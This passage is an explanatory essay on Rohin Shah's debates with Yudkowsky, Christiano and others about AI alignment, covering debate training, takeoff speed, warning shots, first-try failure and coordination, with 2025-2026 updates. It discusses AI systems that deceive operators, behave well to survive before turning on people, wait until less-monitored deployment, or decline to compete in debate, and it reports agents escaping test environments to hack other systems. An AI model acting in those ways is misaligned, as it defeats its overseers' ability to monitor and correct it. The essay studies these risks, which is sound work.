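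Christiano also reasoned from a broad distribution. He suggested that arguments over particular scenarios go badly because every detailed scenario is unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks a scenario fails because it breaks a strong regularity he believes in, while the person who offered it thinks it is only as implausible as any other detailed story.

Soares and another commenter, John Wentworth, defended a more modest use of the mainline. Wentworth compared it to modelling a physical system. After writing down the conditions the system must satisfy, the modeller looks for one example that meets them all, even an unlikely one, to check that the conditions do not contradict each other before deriving anything from them. Shah agreed that this was very useful, though he would not have called it a mainline.

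Wentworth's version of the demand for detail is fair, and it applies to Shah's first disagreement. An example would have to describe an AI system that is strong enough for a pivotal act but whose failure people would survive. Soares asked for a hopeful story in full detail, and Shah linked to a rough document he had written a couple of years earlier. It mostly covers the period before any system could kill everyone. A commenter objected that tools for inspecting an AI system might reveal that it was planning murder without showing how to fix the system, as Yudkowsky had said in November. Shah "totally agreed" that the document did not deal with this.

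### Training by debate

Shah's most detailed proposal in the log was a training method called debate, which he described on 13 November. A person asks a question, and two copies of the same neural network answer it at the same time. The copies then argue, and a human judge decides which answer is better. The winner gets a reward, and a learning algorithm updates the network. Each copy gains by exposing flaws in its opponent's answer, so the judge gets an AI's help in evaluating both answers.

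The questions get harder during training, from mathematical proofs and matters of fact, to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, to what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. The judge assesses the reasoning for a plan without waiting to see its results. Shah said that if the training carried over perfectly to the hardest questions, there should be a large tree of possible arguments that justifies the final plan in terms people can follow. Debate would then address the problem of plans that nobody can check.

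Yudkowsky imagined the final stage as an instruction to email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and mix the proteins that come back. He asked what happens when each AI tells the judge that the other's plan is murderous. Shah worried that a smart system might notice it was arguing against a copy of itself and decline to compete. They did not pursue either problem because Yudkowsky did not believe the training would ever produce a system able to design such things.

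### Whether networks trained on text would learn science

In Yudkowsky's scenario, people tinker with descendants of GPT-4 but never get them to write out reasoning that produces interesting new designs. Meanwhile "Living Zero", an imaginary successor to MuZero that keeps learning throughout its life, becomes good at designing complicated things and ends the world. He reasoned that a text-trained network would have to discover the deep patterns of thought behind scientific writing, and he saw no series of small steps by which training could get it there. Humans had small steps towards engineering, such as mammals' spatial reasoning, early hominids' handaxes and children's play with Lego.

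Shah thought that training on text would eventually reach the deep patterns. He would have been especially surprised if no fairly simple text-only method, such as imitating a person who reasons well, could do it. Yudkowsky objected that scientists have to think at length about a problem, trying out hypotheses and repairing them. Shah expected researchers to solve this with adaptive computation, which lets a network spend more steps on a harder problem. But he conceded that the basic version of debate he described could not compete with Living Zero, since its agents might know only text and would have to learn facts about the physical world from people's feedback.

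Yudkowsky exempted some systems from his prediction. He said that fairly small changes in architecture might make a future "GPT-5" something other than a plain stack of transformers (the type of network used in GPT-3), and then "bets might be off". He expected such a system to go wrong in the same ways as Living Zero, because it would be learning the more powerful and dangerous kind of work.

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at the gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

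The leading systems of 2026 developed from language models, which counts against Yudkowsky's scenario, where written reasoning made no progress and a game-playing system took the lead. It is less clear that this refutes his prediction. These models write out long reasoning before they answer and can spend longer on harder problems, a form of the adaptive computation Shah expected. Their developers also train them both on tasks with checkable answers and on people's opinions of text. Yudkowsky could reasonably argue that such a system falls under his exemption, although the change may lie more in how people train and run the network than in its layers. The Olympiad results support Shah's view that systems built on text could learn to reason through hard problems, though the contest does not test engineering. The purely text-based debate that he called uncompetitive is a different and much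 cruder proposal.

The proofs are weaker evidence about the two thresholds. Proving theorems was at the easy end of Shah's sequence of debates, and a computer can check a proof, though not a plan for changing the world, without anyone having to trust its author. That these systems have not killed everyone does not show what level of capability would be fatal either, since their goals may not be bad enough.

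In March 2022 a commenter asked Yudkowsky why an AI would need lethal abilities to do alignment research, if people could turn part of the problem into mathematics and have a machine search for the proof. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could state a theorem whose proof would save the world. Soares gave part of the reason. People could ask for a procedure that takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns the best action, but a procedure that tries everything already meets that requirement, and it is no help. Much of the work is specifying how good each outcome is. Yudkowsky gave the example of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. He said that anyone who could state the theorem that an AGI would do this would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

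## Takeoff speed and whether danger will show itself in time

Most of Shah's hopes depend on people having a few years to study weaker AI systems before dangerous ones arrive, so that they can find out which safety methods fail. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether progress would be gradual enough to allow this. Shah summarised their debate in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought they were "mostly talking past each other", so he listed the ideas behind each view separately and left out their attempts to answer each other.

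He found five ideas behind the expectation of sudden progress:

1. Something made of many parts has an impact only when all of them work. With 19 of 20 parts finished there is little to see, and the last part then seems to cause a jump.
2. A steady increase in an input can change the result suddenly, as when adding fissile material turns an inert lump into a nuclear explosion.
3. Early prototypes of a fundamentally new approach often achieve little but improve much faster with scale, so the rate of progress jumps once they start to matter.
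4. The evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors shows that fairly small changes can turn shallow, narrow thinking into deep, general thinking.
5. Bureaucracy and regulation keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so growth looks normal until an AI can ignore them.

Four ideas support smooth progress:

1. A metric that people work hard to improve tends to grow smoothly.
2. A good forecast combines the past returns to effort with the amount of effort now going in.
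3. More effort makes progress smoother, so computer chips should improve more smoothly than machine translation, and translation more smoothly than coding assistants.
4. Poor versions of useful AI systems will come before good ones, and by the time the good ones arrive many people will be working on them. Shah's example was Codex, an early coding assistant.

Shah found these ideas "quite compatible" and believed all of them to some degree. He was not sure either man would strongly disagree with any of them, and presumed that they disagreed about something neither had yet made explicit.

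### Parts and metrics

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world almost as much. In his logged conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the point about parts to reply that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability. He said that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing techniques yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also asked who had thought of nearly everything Jeff Bezos did, only sooner, and now ran a business worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

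The best argument for smooth progress is that people will be trying to make AI useful. One group may have a good idea, but if many people are already working on a metric, the idea is unlikely to improve it much more than earlier ideas did. Christiano argued that usefulness could jump between chimpanzees and humans because evolution was not selecting for it, whereas AI developers will be working on it directly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said humans show that a small addition to a design can bring many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

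A toy calculation shows how both ideas can hold. Suppose a machine has 20 parts and its usefulness is the product of their qualities. With every part at 80% quality, the machine has about 1% of its full usefulness. At 90% it has 12%, and at 99% it has 82%. The parts improve smoothly, but most of the usefulness arrives late and within a narrow range of quality. If a part either works or does not, usefulness makes a true jump when that part starts working.

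Such a jump may also come before anyone has much reason to care. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, a participant quoted Christiano's view that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that flying became more like an industry as it improved. On that account, flight began suddenly but affected the economy gradually.

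### Christiano's forecast

People who accept the same list of tendencies can still make incompatible forecasts. Christiano predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. The forecast allows for quite an abrupt acceleration because growth need not be even. For example, annual rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% would also double output in four years.

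Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, and he was confident no four-year doubling would come before it.

Shah's verdict is therefore right about the ideas he listed but does not extend to the whole of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. The fifth idea for sudden progress shows their disagreement. Someone could accept that regulation slows the spread of AI without sharing Yudkowsky's view that this and other forces would hold world output on its trend until the end. Yudkowsky went further in another exchange with Christiano in November 2021, where he evidently did not regard their disagreement as a misunderstanding. He said that if EfficientZero, a game-playing system, had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play,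 as reported, this falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the day.

Shah's later position appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he wrote with a team at Google DeepMind. The paper makes "approximate continuity" a working assumption, meaning that general AI capabilities will not jump sharply while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast, because AI systems that speed up research could make the inputs themselves grow very quickly. The assumption is about capabilities rather than GDP, so Christiano's forecast could be wrong even if the assumption holds.

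By late 2026, AI capabilities were growing much faster than economic output. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", by the evaluation group METR (November 2026), reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was only 2.1% higher than a year before, according to "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). This figure covers one country's output per hour, not world output, but it shows no sign of growth approaching 19% a year.

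The steady doubling matches the smooth view's prediction for a metric that many people are trying to raise. The modest effect on output is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, although businesses may need more time to adopt the technology. Christiano's forecast remains open, since world output has not doubled within one year either.

### Whether the first failures would lead to real fixes

If capabilities grow gradually, dangerous tendencies may appear in systems too weak to do lasting harm. A warning shot is a visible, survivable failure that shows people the danger before a fatal one. Before the MIRI debates, Shah gave his fullest case for expecting such failures in an interview on 6 August 2019 with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra efforts by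 those focused on the long-term future.

The reason he gave most weight was gradual takeoff. He expected AI systems to fail in lesser ways before they failed in ways that cause extinction, and he expected researchers to correct the underlying fault instead of hiding it and carrying on. By "gradual" he meant that AI would become twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four, though not necessarily slowly. If AI instead went from below human level to 10,000 times human level in a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. He had little confidence in that figure because he could not picture such a world.

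Shah also thought an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have deceived people first, since otherwise they would turn it off. He would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people. One of the interviewers, Asya Bergal, asked whether researchers might mistake deception for an ordinary error. Shah thought this unlikely, but admitted he had no particular argument against it.

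As evidence that researchers make real repairs, Shah cited the large amount of work on fairness that began after people noticed unfair AI systems. This shows that researchers respond to a problem, but not that they solve it. Developers also kept deploying those systems, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. That reasoning would not apply to a system that might kill everyone.

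About five months later, Shah summarised the interview in his newsletter and said he should have emphasised more that researchers would not ignore warning signs. He thought a likely crux was whether they would solve the problems or apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He also called gradual takeoff his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. In January 2022 he did not list gradual takeoff among his three disagreements with Yudkowsky, though he still contrasted his view that heuristics would deepen gradually with Yudkowsky's expectation of a sharper change.

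Shah and Yudkowsky discussed repairs directly in November 2021. In the scaled-up MuZero story, the system visibly tries to manipulate people while it is still weak, which both agreed would be a warning sign. Shah said that whether the programmers worried about it was potentially a crux for the probability of doom, though it didn't feel like "the main action". Yudkowsky supposed, for the sake of argument, that DeepMind's leaders would understand exactly what they were seeing. He said they still couldn't fix the problem, because they could remove the visible sign but not its cause. AGI would also keep getting easier for others to build, so if DeepMind held back, he said, it could only wait for somebody else to destroy the world.

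Shah replied that he would also expect trouble if he shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about the difficulty of alignment and no agreement against racing were already in place. A warning is useful only if people can fix the problem or can all stop, so Shah thought the difficulty of alignment mattered more here than whether anyone noticed the warning.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the clearest signs would appear. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he imagined AIs at three levels of capability. The weakest might avoid some of the behaviour its operators disliked, and they would most likely congratulate themselves on how good it was. A stronger AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing, because it would not want to be caught. An AI that was sure it could hide everything would act, perhaps only hours later in its development. The operators would see good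 behaviour followed by catastrophe, even though capability had risen smoothly.

This argument works only if the 95% system knows that it would be caught. A system that overestimated its ability to hide would act too early and warn people. Shah's hope therefore depends on AI systems trying to deceive people before they can judge their chances well. Training could remove these early attempts by penalising the ones people catch, but that might teach the systems either not to deceive or to deceive more carefully.

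In the March 2022 question session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a participant other than Shah listed as open questions whether to expect warning shots and whether they would help or do harm. Someone else asked Shah how likely it was that an AI catastrophe would come only after developers had deployed the system. Shah's answer was about 95%. He reasoned that people probably monitor a system less closely after deployment, and that more than 99% of its inputs come then, so a system waiting for an opportunity would most likely find it during that period.

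The failures that drew official attention in 2026 happened during testing. Reuters (December 2026), in an account of a Bloomberg report, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Shah had predicted in 2019 that there would be visible failures that people survived, and these fit that description. They do not settle the harder half of his prediction, which would require the developers to have removed whatever led the agents to break out, rather than just closing the route they used.

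### Having to succeed on the first try

On 7 November, Ngo remarked that whenever he asked Yudkowsky whether something was impossible, Yudkowsky said it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added, "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you". Shah thought this condition might be the crux of the whole disagreement, and he distinguished two meanings of it.

On the weaker reading, people die if they fail to align the first superintelligence that they cannot control. Shah considered this clearly true. The stronger reading adds that people will learn approximately nothing about that situation from experiments on systems they *can* control. Shah mostly disagreed with this, but said that if Yudkowsky believed it, that would explain much of his confidence in doom.

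Shah could think of three reasons someone might hold the stronger view:

- Weaker systems respond well to alignment methods only because they lack the core of general intelligence.
- Weaker systems are already misaligned, but they behave well in order to survive and turn on people later.
- Takeoff is so fast that people have little time to study the most advanced systems that are still safe.

A gradual takeoff in Shah's sense would weaken the last reason if it also left enough calendar time for the studies. It would help much less with a system that behaves well on purpose, because researchers could run experiments for years and get reassuring results every time. They would need some way to find out why the system behaved well.

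Yudkowsky did not accept the stronger reading as Shah had put it. He said people do learn something from early failures, and gave the example of the Dartmouth project, which he dated to 1955. Its researchers hoped to produce strong AI over a summer. They learned from failing that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but the failure "didn't show them the correct way to build AGI in 1957 instead". A failed alignment experiment might likewise show that a method does not work, but not suggest a better one.

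Yudkowsky also used his rocket comparison to make a point about the number of attempts. In it, the first four rockets blow up despite the engineers' care, but the engineers can then build a fifth. Similarly, a founder whose first company fails may do better with a second. Yudkowsky thought that alignment researchers were at the hopeful start of this cycle, but that their decisive failure would kill everyone before they could learn from it. He wanted them to become as pessimistic now as experience would eventually make them.

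Both comparisons leave room for Shah's view. The Dartmouth failure did not supply a design, but decades of further experiments helped produce capable AI. Rocket engineers test engines on the ground, where an explosion destroys the engine but doesn't kill a crew. The usefulness of these tests depends on how closely they resemble flight. Similarly, experiments on controllable AI are valuable if later systems fail for similar reasons, but far less valuable if the decisive difference is that a later system can overpower its makers.

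Shah offered to bet on whether researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and saw them fail. Yudkowsky asked how they could bet on it, since he was describing attitudes he already saw. Shah then realised that by "fail" Yudkowsky meant a superintelligence killing everyone, and withdrew the offer because nobody would be left to settle the bet. They could have bet on how researchers would react to smaller failures, but that would have tested Yudkowsky's account of their psychology, not his forecast that an attempt would kill everyone.

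Christiano drew much the same distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. He and Shah were close on this point, regardless of what Shah thought of the two sides' ideas about takeoff.

### Some coordination

Shah's third disagreement with Yudkowsky was that Shah expected "some coordination" to avoid the riskiest actions. He gave no argument for this in the newsletter, but in the 2019 interview he argued that a developer that races a little faster gains a little more power and slightly raises the chance of extinction, which would be as bad for that developer as for everyone else. He thought the extra power wasn't worth the added risk for any developer, so all would do best to be cautious. He would worry more if the danger were real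 but not everyone believed in it, or if racing slightly faster made a developer much more likely to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Yudkowsky expected AGI to keep getting easier to build, which would increase the number of developers who have to hold back. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would do so is about 36%. Shared rules could improve those odds, but a developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe will see no reason to stop. Visible failures might persuade some of these developers, so Shah's hope for coordination depends partly on his hope for early warnings.

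In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky used the Covid pandemic to argue that a visible emergency does not guarantee a sensible response. People reacted, but they did not build many more vaccine factories, and regulators still moved slowly. The difficulty of coordination had also moved Ngo towards Yudkowsky's position more than anything else had. Christiano conceded in his 2022 post that the world might respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk.

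In the March session, Shah called civilisation "pretty pathetic" at doing good compared with what it could accomplish, though he added that the world still runs mostly smoothly. He expected regulation to reduce the risk on balance, mainly because it would be hard to do worse than no regulation. If he included a military race to AGI, he thought government involvement would do more harm than good, but he called this view very unstable. He also said that disagreements about how intelligence works mattered far more than those about how sensibly society would behave.

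By early December 2026 officials had begun to respond, though mostly with plans. Reuters reported that the European Commission intended to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argued that the law didn't cover the companies' testing because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

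"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which is close to the coordination Shah had in mind, but none was law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would double five times in that period, to 32 times their starting length.
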